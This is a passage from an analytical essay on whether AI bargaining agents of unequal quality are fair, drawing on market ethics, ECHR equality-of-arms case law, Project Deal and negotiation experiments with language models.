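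The theorem leaves out bargaining skill because nobody bargains in a perfectly competitive market, where everyone takes the going price. It therefore doesn't show that lopsided bargaining is harmless. The bicycle example does show this, but only for a single job on which the two sides reach a deal. If the customer's limit were $85 and the shop's agent held out for $88, there would be no deal, and the two sides would miss out on a possible gain of $25.

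Hard bargaining can also reduce how much people trade. Heath points out in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that a seller who deals with only one buyer may do best by selling less at a higher price. Suppose overhauling a second bicycle is worth $72 to the customer. At $70 per bicycle she pays for both, the total gain is $52, and the shop gets $20 of it. At $88 she pays for only one. The total gain falls to $40, but the shop now gets $28, so its agent charges the higher price.

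A very capable agent could avoid that waste by charging $88 for the first bicycle and $71 for the second. The total gain would return to $52, but the customer would get only $13 of it, compared with $32 when both repairs cost $70. A better agent on one side can therefore make a deal both more efficient and more lopsided. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect a similar effect from personalised pricing. When firms know more about what each buyer wants, fewer worthwhile sales fall through, but firms may also charge more to the people least likely to walk away.

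### Hard bargaining and sharp practice

The philosopher Heath defends partisanship in business with an argument known as the market failures approach. Two shops that keep cutting prices to win each other's customers both earn less than they would if they agreed to stop. Society encourages them to compete anyway, because buyers benefit and because people can judge from competitive prices how scarce things are. Heath concludes that a manager may aim only at profit, as long as the methods are consistent with the efficiency that justifies the market.

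Heath's main rule is not to exploit market failures, chiefly costs that fall on outsiders, information that one side lacks, and market power. He does not rely on the law alone to prevent this, because regulators cannot write or enforce a rule against every harmful tactic. His most serious example is the Hungarian paprika makers who, in 1994, ground old lead paint into their product to improve its colour. Honest producers came under pressure to copy them, and people were poisoned. Heath does allow hard bargaining and aggressive pricing.

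His rule concerns how an agent gets its price, not how much more capable it is than the other side's agent. If the shop's agent gets $88 by being patient and making few concessions, it has done nothing wrong. If it gets $88 by falsely claiming that the frame is cracked, it has exploited the customer's ignorance. If it gets $88 because the shop is the only one in town, it has exploited market power.

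The rule about information is harder to apply to a superior model, because much of its superiority lies in knowing and inferring more. Suppose the shop's agent realises that the customer's agent doesn't know what an overhaul usually costs. If Heath's rule covers only facts about the product, the shop's agent may exploit that ignorance. The rule forbids much of what a better agent would naturally do if it also covers facts about the market. This wider reading fits Heath's reasoning better. A customer who doesn't know the going rate will not leave for a cheaper shop, so profiting from her ignorance weakens the competition that is supposed to justify the shop's pursuit of profit.

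Heath admits that real markets never meet all the conditions for efficiency, and Endörfer and Larue argue that this leaves him with a choice between two unsatisfactory standards. He can ask people to bargain as if the market were perfect, which requires knowledge they don't have. Or he can ask only that deals benefit both sides, a much weaker test that a price of $99 for the overhaul would pass.

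### What can the customer with the weaker agent object to?

Efficiency cannot justify the move from $80 to $88. Endörfer and Larue make this point with a harsher case. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers switch from Ann's red apples to Bob's newly fashionable blue ones. Bob prospers, while Ann, who has no savings, starves. The market was efficient both before and after the change, so no gain in efficiency can justify what happened to Ann. The shop can reply that the customer was never entitled to a price of $80, and Suttle agrees that a market guarantees nobody a particular result. But then the fairness of the price depends entirely on the fairness of the process that led to it.

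Brian Barry's point about boxers of different weights applies to that process, since the shop's agent may obey every rule and still outclass the customer's. Barry called the missing element background fairness. The usual market example is inherited wealth, which Agmon connects with John Rawls. Rawls argued that many separate deals that each seem fair can gradually destroy the conditions under which people make free and fair agreements, so institutions have to keep correcting the distribution. Losing $8 on one repair is trivial, but a household whose agent is slightly worse in every negotiation will pay more for rent, insurance and repairs year after year.

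Heath responds to worries about distribution by proposing to leave prices alone and redistribute wealth. He relies on the second fundamental welfare theorem, according to which a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution if people start with the right assets. This works better for differences in wealth than for differences in bargaining skill. A tax office can find out what a household earns, but it can't easily find out how much the household overpaid because its agent bargained badly.

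Good alternatives can protect the customer even if her agent is weak. Suppose another shop offers the same overhaul for $70. She will refuse to pay the first shop more than that, so the agents bargain only over the $10 between $60 and $70. An even split gives a price of $65, and a split that gives the shop 70% gives a price of $67, so the shop's advantage in skill is worth $2 instead of $8.

She loses this protection if every shop has an equally strong agent and she has to bargain with them one at a time. She then expects to pay about $88 wherever she goes, so threatening to leave gains her nothing. But strong agents on the other side do not always have this effect. Heath explains that when several sellers compete for the same buyers, each is tempted to undercut the rest, even when they have better agents. If the customer's agent can ask ten shops for quotes at the same time, it can make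 them compete on price without being a good negotiator. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make this kind of search very easy, and some firms to respond by making their prices harder to compare.

A further objection is based on Suttle's account of unfair competition as a form of domination, meaning exposure to someone else's power to interfere arbitrarily with one's choices. In a competitive market, each seller can take business from the others but none can set the terms for all of them. If one firm gains that power, the smaller ones depend on its goodwill even when it leaves them alone. Losing business by being worse at the job is different. British Leyland lost customers in the 1970s because its cars were unreliable, and Suttle thinks it had no complaint about unfair competition.

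By this reasoning, a shop also has no complaint when it loses work because its rival's agent finds customers better deals. Suttle's account is about rivals, but the idea extends to buyers and sellers. A landlord's excellent agent gives him little power over a tenant who can easily move, but if he owns most of the flats in town, the same agent helps him use the power he already has.

Agmon has since moved closer to requiring a balance of power within markets. In a 2026 article for the website ProMarket, Agmon and Bagg argue that no regulator can entirely stop firms from undermining their rivals, for example by selling below cost until the rivals close, because some firms will always find it profitable. A firm is less likely to try this, or to succeed, if its rivals are strong enough to respond. Agmon and Bagg therefore favour strict antitrust enforcement and would let workers and small businesses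 coordinate. Their argument supports limiting large differences in economic power, but it would not require two bargainers to have equally good models.

The customer may also have agreed to the price without knowing that her agent was weak. Heath cites the political theorist Arthur Applbaum, who argues that expecting a hard game is not the same as consenting to its rules, especially when the alternatives are poor. A used-car buyer may expect the dealer to lie, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to lie. A customer with a weak agent may not even expect the disadvantage. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf, people with a weaker agent did not notice. Someone who thinks $88 is a good price has no reason to look elsewhere, so having alternatives doesn't help her.

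### Cheap agents and the gains from bargaining

The comparison so far has been between unequal and equal negotiation, but often the real alternative is no negotiation, because bargaining would cost more than it could gain. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, bases a hopeful case for partisan agents on this fact in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal that left both better off than either a ban or unlimited pollution would. Finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them usually costs too much, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. Obadia (2026) makes a similar prediction in a research programme thesis for ARIA, a British government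 funding agency.

In one of Krier's examples, a parent's agent takes account of her child's asthma when it sets a price for diesel trucks to use her street. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, the other residents' agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier also thinks agents could help weak parties combine. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. Agmon and Bagg's argument supports this kind of coordination among weaker parties. Heath is more suspicious of it in ordinary markets, because buyers who band together to hold down a price can mislead suppliers about how much people want the product.

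Krier accepts that even when bargaining is easy, who ends up richer depends partly on who holds the rights at the start. Suppose the detour would cost a trucking company $10 and the fumes do $6 of harm to the residents. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company pays them between $6 and $10 and drives through. If the company has a right to use the street, it drives through and pays nothing, because the residents would offer at most $6 to stop it. The truck takes the same route in both cases, but the residents are better off in the first. Krier adds that poverty can also affect whether pollution goes ahead, since a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash.

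The quality of the agents also affects who gains. Shahidi and colleagues, who are optimistic about how much agents can save, warn that "efficiency improvements do not determine the distribution of rents", meaning the gains each side captures. The bicycle repair example shows why, and the table adds what each side spends on bargaining, in time or fees.

| | Price | Bargaining cost per side | Shop's net gain | Customer's net gain | Total |
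|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People bargain, at high cost | No deal | $25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| People bargain, at low cost | $80 | $5 | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Equal AI agents | $80 | $1 | $19 | $19 | $38 |
| Shop has the better AI agent | $88 | $1 | $27 | $11 | $38 |

If bargaining used to cost too much, the customer gains $11 from a deal that would not otherwise have happened, even though her agent is the weaker one. Krier mostly has this situation in mind, and his argument here does not depend on equally capable agents. If she used to bargain for herself at low cost, her gain falls from $15 to $11 while the total gain rises from $30 to $38. Both cases will be common, so a large saving in transaction costs across the economy could still leave many people worse off.

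Replacing rules with bargaining also makes the quality of agents matter where it did not before. Krier dislikes blanket bans because they treat trivial and serious harms alike, but a ban on diesel trucks protects a child with asthma whether or not her parents have a good agent. If agents negotiate the price of access to the street instead, her protection depends partly on how well her parents' agent bargains. Krier proposes a publicly or charitably funded baseline service for people who cannot afford an agent, which suggests he sees the problem.

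### Which market defences need parity?

Neither the efficiency defence nor the consent defence needs equally capable bargainers. The efficiency defence needs sellers who compete, buyers who know what they are buying, and agents that don't lose good deals by asking for too much. For the consent defence, it is enough that a customer can compare offers and knows roughly how good her agent is. She has then meaningfully agreed to the price, even if the shop's agent was better. Both defences fail when information or alternatives are missing, and giving both sides the same model would not necessarily supply them. If only one shop in town can do a repair, for example, the customer has no other offer to compare, even if her agent is as good as the shop's.

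The market defence of partisan agents needs roughly equal bargainers if it holds that a price is fair because both sides pressed as hard as they could. This is the courtroom argument applied to a sale, and it is not convincing if one side's agent regularly takes 70% of the surplus.

Parity also matters more when alternatives are poor. Someone whose house has flooded can claim only from her own insurer, so the outcome depends heavily on how well her agent argues. The tenant renewing her lease is usually in a better position. She would pay up to $2,000 a month if she had nowhere else to go. But if a similar flat nearby costs $1,780 and moving would cost her the equivalent of another $50 a month, she will refuse to pay more than $1,830. Even the best agent can then get the landlord at most $130 above his minimum of $1,700, instead of $300. If the landlord also owns the flat nearby and asks $2,000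 for both, however, she has to rely on her own agent to bring the rent down.

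## What has to be equal between the two sides, and how equal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights explained that equality of arms in a dispute between private parties requires each side to have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not put it at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. This test sets a minimum for each side and limits the difference between them, but it allows one side to have more money and better lawyers.

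### Equality of arms in two cases

Dombo, a Dutch company, sued its bank for breaking a spoken agreement to extend its credit. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had attended the meeting where the bank supposedly agreed. Dutch law did not then let parties testify in their own cases. The appeal court treated the director as the company itself and refused to hear him, but it heard the branch manager, who was only the bank's employee. Dombo lost. The European Court found a violation of Article 6 by five votes to four. It awarded nothing for the lost claim, because it could not tell whether the director's evidence would have won the case. A party can therefore show that it was at a substantial disadvantage without proving that this changed the result.

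Dombo had a lawyer, filed long written arguments and called six other witnesses, so its complaint was about a rule of evidence, not a lack of resources. Judge Martens, who dissented, thought equality of arms in civil cases could only be formal. In his view, both sides should have the same opportunity to present arguments and evidence, but courts need not adjust their rules to give them equal chances of success.

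*Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) concerned an imbalance of money. McDonald's had sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a leaflet that attacked the company. Steel earned about £65 a week when she had bar work, and Morris was an unemployed single father. Legal aid did not cover libel, so they mostly defended themselves, both in 28 preliminary applications and at trial. The trial lasted 313 court days, the longest in English history, and involved 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. They had roughly £40,000 in donations and occasional help from volunteer lawyers. McDonald's had an experienced libel team and spent more than £10 million, according to an estimate the British government cited.

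The defendants proved some of the leaflet's statements true but lost overall, and after an appeal they owed £36,000 and £40,000 respectively. The European Court accepted that the English judges had given them considerable leeway, but held that neither this nor sporadic volunteer help could replace "competent and sustained representation" by an experienced lawyer. It found that the refusal of legal aid had contributed to an unacceptable inequality of arms. It also held that a state need not use public money to ensure "total equality of arms".

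The court compared this with an earlier libel case, *McVicar*, in which it had not required legal aid. McVicar was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor represented him before the trial and on appeal.

The European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 6 lists other differences the court has tolerated. In *Ankerl v. Switzerland*, one side's witness gave evidence under oath and the other side's did not, but this had not influenced the outcome. In *Ali Riza v. Switzerland*, one side had more time to prepare a reply, but the case was fairly simple and the other side had already had many chances to argue it. The court seems to ask whether a disadvantage was serious enough to affect the result, without requiring proof that it did.

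These duties fall on the state. In the McDonald's case, Britain was held responsible for the inequality, and Article 6 did not forbid the company to hire good lawyers. Article 6 also does not cover a private negotiation over rent. The test is a useful standard of fairness for partisan AI agents, but it imposes no duty on the person who has the better agent.

### Rights, resources, quality and chances

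Two sides can be equal in their procedural rights, their resources, the quality of their representation, or their chances given the merits of their cases. The tenant's dispute over her $1,500 deposit shows how they can be equal in one of these ways but not in another.

If the court lets both the tenant and the landlord file documents, call an expert and speak for half an hour, they have equal procedural rights. But their resources are unequal if the landlord pays $400 for a report on the damaged floor and the tenant cannot afford one.

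Now suppose a charity gives her $400. Her agent spends it on an expert who estimates what the floor is worth, but the judge needs to know what damaged it. She has as much to spend as the landlord, but her representation is worse.

The two sides have equal chances given the merits if a tenant who deserves to win is as likely to win as a landlord who deserves to win. Even equally good agents would not guarantee this. The only record of the tenant's complaint about the leak may be in the landlord's repair system. If he has deleted the record, or her agent does not know to ask for it, she can lose a case she should have won. If most landlords who go to court are in the right, most of them should win, so equal chances in this sense do not require each side to win half the time.

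Dombo lacked an equal procedural right. Steel and Morris had the same formal rights as McDonald's, and the judges were lenient with them, but they lacked the resources and representation to use those rights properly. Martens's formal reading would protect a litigant like Dombo if a rule really did treat the two sides differently, but it would do little for Steel and Morris.

Equal chances given the merits come closest to a court's purpose, but nobody can check them directly because in most disputes nobody knows for certain who deserved to win. Reformers therefore have to rely on the other kinds of equality as evidence. Similar results are weak evidence of similar representation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in a trading game and found that they can get similar overall results while behaving differently. People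 made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

### What makes one side's AI agents stronger

*Agentic Inequality* distinguishes three dimensions of inequality: availability, quality and quantity. Even if an agent is on sale, it may be unavailable to the tenant because she can't afford it or because it works badly in her language. She may also have a capable model but lack the software that lets it search records, track deadlines and file documents.

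An agent's quality depends on its model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and its disposition. These can change separately. Falling prices might give the tenant a model that reasons as well as the landlord's, while only the landlord's agent can search the building's repair records. The effect of disposition depends on the setting, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.

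The number of agents matters because the landlord can run many on one case, each trying a different line of argument. Extra agents help most on hard tasks, but the benefit shrinks quickly if they are all alike. A varied group of weaker agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one, so a tenants' association could make up for some of its disadvantage by combining several cheap models.

*Agentic Inequality* counts access to private databases as part of quality, but data needs separate attention because a better model does not supply it. The European Court's guide lists *Yvon v. France* as an example of unequal arms, partly because one party had much better access to relevant information. How much data helps depends on what an agent has to do with it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating models what the other side valued.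 The models understood this accurately, but knowing it did not reliably get them better deals, and opening offers largely determined the final terms. Stronger negotiators would probably benefit more from the same information. A repair log that shows when a leak began is easier to use, since even a mediocre agent can attach it to the file.

### Why the same model may not equalise the sides

Even if both sides used the same model, they could differ in how well they instruct it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. When the researchers matched each agent with different counterparties, they found that the writer of its instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The principals'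 gender and personality helped to explain the results, although the agents did not know either. Notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* describe the task as bargaining over cars. Poor instructions only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones explained the principal's goals and a strategy for reaching them.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, by contrast, people's negotiating instructions barely mattered, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The results may differ because Claude first interviewed Project Deal's participants about their goods, prices and preferred style, and the answers shaped each agent's instructions. An interview like this could help someone who does not know what an agent needs to be told, so unequal skill at giving instructions may be easier to fix than unequal models.

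Principals also differ in how far they follow good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a trading game with help from a model that was better at it than humans are. The model served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. People often changed or ignored the adviser's and coach's suggestions, and drifted back towards the trades they would have made unaided. The delegate had the same abilities but produced larger gains, because nobody filtered its proposals. A tenant who overrides her agent may therefore get less from it than a landlord who lets the same agent act for him.

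The parties' circumstances can matter even if both agents are perfect. Suppose two identical agents take turns proposing how to divide the $300 surplus in the lease negotiation. Each round of delay costs the landlord 10% of what he would gain from a deal. It costs the tenant 20%, because she must soon find somewhere else to live. Let *x* be the landlord's share if he makes the first offer, and *y* the tenant's share if she does. Each agent offers the other side just enough to make waiting pointless, so:

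*x* = 1 − 0.8*y* and *y* = 1 − 0.9*x*

Solving these gives *x* ≈ 0.71, so the landlord gets about $214 of the $300 and the rent is $1,914. If delay cost them both 10%, he would get about $158 by going first. The $56 difference comes entirely from his being better able to wait. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply-chain deals, also treats the models' capability and the parties' patience as separate influences on the outcome.

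The side that already holds the money also has an advantage. In the game in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held a sum with instructions to keep it, and another asked for some. Rewriting the request produced equivalent outcomes. A landlord holding a deposit is in a similar position, so a more eloquent agent for the tenant may do little to move him. The money in this game was fictional and the requester could not deceive, so the finding may not carry over to other disputes, particularly those decided by a judge, who has no instructions to refuse.

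### Strict equality, sufficiency or a limit on the gap

Strict equality would require both sides to be represented equally well. Sufficiency would require each side's representation to be good enough to put its case properly, however good the other side's is. A limit on the gap would allow differences in quality up to some maximum. Suppose we could score an agent's quality in a given dispute out of 100, with 60 as adequate and 15 points as the largest permitted gap. Quality has too many parts for one score, but this simplification shows where the three standards give different results.

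| | Tenant's agent | Landlord's agent | Strict equality | Sufficiency | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 30 | 30 | Met | Not met | Met |
| One weak, one adequate | 55 | 65 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Both adequate, one slightly better | 65 | 75 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Both adequate, one much better | 65 | 95 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Both excellent | 95 | 95 | Met | Met | Met |

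The best argument for strict equality is that an advocate's value depends on who is on the other side. An agent that scores 65 helps its side much more against one that scores 40 than against one that scores 95. If the court owes both parties the same concern, it has no obvious reason to let a difference in wealth reduce either one's chances. Any permitted gap would also favour the richer side, which could buy as much advantage as the rules allowed. But strict equality would allow both agents to be weak, and it is impossible in practice because people using the same model would still differ in skill, data and patience.

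Defenders of sufficiency can reply that people go to court to have their case heard. Once the tenant's agent has put her case well, she has been heard, even if the landlord's agent is better. Sufficiency also doesn't require taking a better agent away from anyone. *Agentic Inequality* mentions a similar ideal called universal basic agency, under which everyone is entitled to agents of sufficient quality even if others have stronger ones.

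In a lawsuit, however, what counts as sufficient depends on the opponent. The tenant's agent might be able to explain the leak clearly and answer a ten-page reply, but it may miss the page that matters if the landlord's agents file 400 pages of precedents and expert evidence. Someone who could have managed a two-day libel trial alone would still have needed a lawyer in the McDonald's case. In friction competition, a floor that ignores the other side's strength will often be too low.

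A limit on the gap addresses this by testing the effect of the difference. It spares courts from dealing with small advantages, and it rules out large ones even when both sides are competent. Its main weakness is that two poor agents can satisfy it. It is also hard to apply in advance, because the same gap may decide one case and make no difference to another.

The standards differ most when the tenant's agent scores 65 and the landlord's scores 95. Her agent presents a dated photograph of the leak and answers his main arguments. His agent does the same for him, and also rehearses the hearing a thousand times against a simulated judge to find the most persuasive order for its arguments. By the standard of sufficiency, she has no complaint. That seems right if her photograph settles the matter, because his extra 30 points then change nothing. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, those points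 may decide the case, and the merits don't justify the result. Many of the cases that reach trial are close, as Agmon points out, so sufficiency alone is too weak a standard for courts.

The European Court's test avoids the worst results of each standard by combining two of them. It sets a minimum by requiring a reasonable opportunity to present a case, and it limits the gap between the sides by ruling out substantial disadvantage. Only the third and fifth rows of the table meet both requirements.

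### What each defence of partisanship requires

The claim that rival advocates correct each other's biases depends on this combined standard of adequate and roughly equal representation, but not on strict equality. If the landlord's agent is slightly better, the tenant's agent can still expose a misleading account of the leak, and the judge can allow for a small difference in polish.

Other arguments for adversarial courts require less equality. Fuller argues that judges think more clearly when they leave advocacy to others, which requires advocates competent enough that the judge doesn't have to do their work. Edmundson's argument about keeping the peace requires each litigant to feel that someone fought properly for her. Sufficiently good advocates on both sides would probably satisfy both arguments, even if one were better, although a litigant may lose that feeling if she watches a much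 stronger opponent easily defeat her agent.

Formal justice sets the highest standard. If like cases must have like prospects, any difference in representation that changes those prospects is objectionable, however competent both sides are. A difference in models or budgets that has no effect on the verdict does not violate this standard. In practice, formal justice permits only a very small gap in close cases and requires a floor so that deserving parties can win.

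In markets, the efficiency and consent defences require only that an agent be good enough to compare flats, understand the lease and recognise a bad offer. The claim that a rent is fair because both sides bargained hard also requires a limit on the gap between the two sides. As the $1,914 rent shows, that limit has to cover patience and alternatives as well as the quality of the agents.

### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

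To decide whether a fair hearing requires legal aid, the European Court considers what is at stake, how complicated the law and procedure are, and how well the person can represent herself. The stakes matter because they affect how much it is worth spending to close a gap between the two sides. Suppose a gap between two agents adds *p* to the chance that the tenant loses a case she deserves to win, losing costs her *L*, and closing the gap would cost *C*. Closing it prevents an expected loss of *pL*, so it is worth paying for if *pL* is greater than *C*.

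If *p* is 5% and she is fighting over a $1,500 deposit, the expected loss is $75. If the landlord is trying to evict her and losing her home would cost her the equivalent of $40,000, the expected loss is $2,000. Help that costs $200 is worthwhile only in the eviction case. At that price, we could tolerate a gap that raised her chance of a wrongful loss by up to about 13 percentage points in the deposit case, but only 0.5 points in the eviction case.

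The same sum of money can also matter more to one person than another. The £36,000 award against Steel was more than ten years' pay at £65 a week, and the court considered the size of the awards relative to the defendants' low incomes. A fixed threshold in dollars or pounds would not account for that difference.

Complexity should affect the standard separately from the stakes, mainly by raising the floor. An eviction case that depends on whether the tenant paid one month's rent may need only a bank statement, even if she has a lot to lose, while a smaller dispute about the cause of a leak may need an expert.

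A standard based on the stakes of each dispute could still miss the harm from many small ones. If a landlord has 100 deposit disputes a year with tenants who deserve to win, an expected loss of $75 per tenant adds up to $7,500. Paying $200 to help each tenant would cost $20,000, more than the expected harm. But it might cost very little to make the landlord's agent disclose the repair log in every case. When one party uses the same agent against many people, it makes sense to judge the gap by its effect on all of them.

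High stakes also give the richer side a reason to spend more, so the gap between the two sides is likely to grow in exactly the disputes where it should be smallest. A landlord who would never pay for a thousand rehearsals to keep a $1,500 deposit might do so to empty a valuable building.

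## How much does the side with the stronger model gain in a negotiation?

To judge whether the gap between two agents is too large, we need to know how much it changes the result. Researchers have measured this in price negotiations by giving the two sides different models. The side with the more capable model usually got better terms, but its advantage varied widely, and some models that do well on general tests bargained badly.

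### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office for Project Deal, a week-long market in second-hand goods where AI agents did all the trading. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

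The same people offered the same goods in every market, so Anthropic could compare what an item sold for with different agents. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05 (the median was $12). In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

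On these estimates, upgrading both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the average price by only 23 cents, which matters for proposals to cap or match the two sides' models. But a seller with Opus facing a buyer with Haiku would get about $5.13 more than if they swapped models. This assumes that the two effects add up. The observed average price was $24.18 when Opus agents sold to Haiku agents and $18.63 when both sides used Opus, though this comparison does not control for the items sold.

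People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, which is a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4. Missing a deal can cost more than getting a bad price. A buyer who values a lamp at $30 loses $2 if her agent pays $14 instead of $12, but she loses the whole $18 gain if her agent never finds the lamp. But people with Haiku would probably have made some of those extra deals otherwise, because only one person can buy a given lamp.

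The participants did not seem to notice who had the better agent. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about prices. An average near 4 can hide complaints if some people think a deal favours the buyer and others think it favours the seller. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The same split would have been statistically significant in a group four times as large. But participants saw their results from all four markets together, so they were more likely to spot a bad price than an ordinary customer who sees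 only one.

Project Deal's setting limits how far its results apply to other markets. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and one told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic compared its best model with its smallest and tested no other company's models. The agents also chose their trading partners, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities. That benefits a principal as much as skilful haggling does, but it would not help someone who can only negotiate with her own landlord.

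Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents exchange books for employees at six offices. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about what people liked to read. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Where people value goods very differently, a longer interview might therefore help them more than a better model.

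### Haggling over a list price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in simulated negotiations over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself.

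The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated how much a principal loses by using a weak model. They started with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models at bargaining, and replaced one copy with a weaker model. The table compares the payments before and after the replacement.

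| Weaker model | If the buyer uses it | If the seller uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Buyer pays 2.1% more | Seller receives 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Buyer pays 2.1% more | Seller receives 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Buyer pays 1.1% more | Seller receives 6.9% less |

The retail price probably explains part of the difference between buyers and sellers. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled about 6% below it, so a buyer who paid the retail price without haggling would lose little. A weak seller could lose much more, because its opponent could push the price down towards the wholesale cost. In Project Deal, where the second-hand goods had no official retail price, a better model was worth nearly the same to buyers and sellers.

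The losses in the right-hand column are shares of the seller's revenue, so the percentage loss in profit would be larger. If a seller pays $80 for something and sells it for $100, a 14% lower price cuts her profit from $20 to $6. The averages also depend heavily on the most expensive items, since the typical payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million. Zhu and colleagues included only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, so the table leaves out the cost of failed deals.

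The nine models are now old; GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest came out in 2025. The weak ones made mistakes that a good negotiator would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, and some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. A cheap model today would probably do better, so the percentages in the table are a poor estimate of how much a principal would lose by using a weaker agent now.

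### Larger gains, less evenly shared

A stronger agent can find deals that a weaker one would miss, and the other side may benefit too. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, examined this possibility in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided up items, negotiated treaties or decided together how to spend a public budget. The paper measured a model's capability partly by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

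More capable agents increased the total gain from a deal, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models, so the problem is not confined to obsolete ones. Treaty negotiations were less sensitive to gaps in capability than the other two games.

Both effects could occur in the tenant's lease negotiation. Suppose the landlord's new agent suggests a two-year lease, which saves the tenant the worry of moving and the landlord the cost of finding a new tenant. The surplus rises from $300 a month to $360. If they still split it evenly, the tenant gets $180 instead of $150. But if the new agent also wins the landlord 60%, she gets $144, less than before. She benefits from the better agent only if her share stays above about 42%.

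The supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measure more precisely how capability affects the total gain and its division. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many goods to order and what to pay, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both sides used the same model, flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. In 19.2% of its negotiations, the weakest group also agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, which the flagships never did. Nearly all of these contracts came from two older models that do not reason before answering.

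The researchers also paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with its smaller sibling, GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Buyers got 52.3% of the surplus when they had the better model and 35.2% when the seller had it. On the original $300 surplus in the lease negotiation, that difference would be worth about $51 a month to the tenant. Most of the stronger model's gain came out of the weaker one's share, since the unequal pairs achieved about the same total surplus as the equal ones. As a seller, GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer before agreeing.

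The seller's model again mattered more than the buyer's, but by a much smaller margin than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Changing the seller's model moved the buyer's share by 6.7 or 14.4 points, depending on the buyer's model, while changing the buyer's model moved it by 2.7 or 10.4 points.

### Why general capability is a poor guide

When the researchers paired flagship models from different companies, the results depended heavily on which model bought and which sold. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 79.0% of the surplus when it bought from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When the roles were swapped, Qwen3-Max got only 61.2% as the buyer. Gemini opened aggressively, with first offers that would have given it 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max tended to make passive, cost-based offers as the seller.

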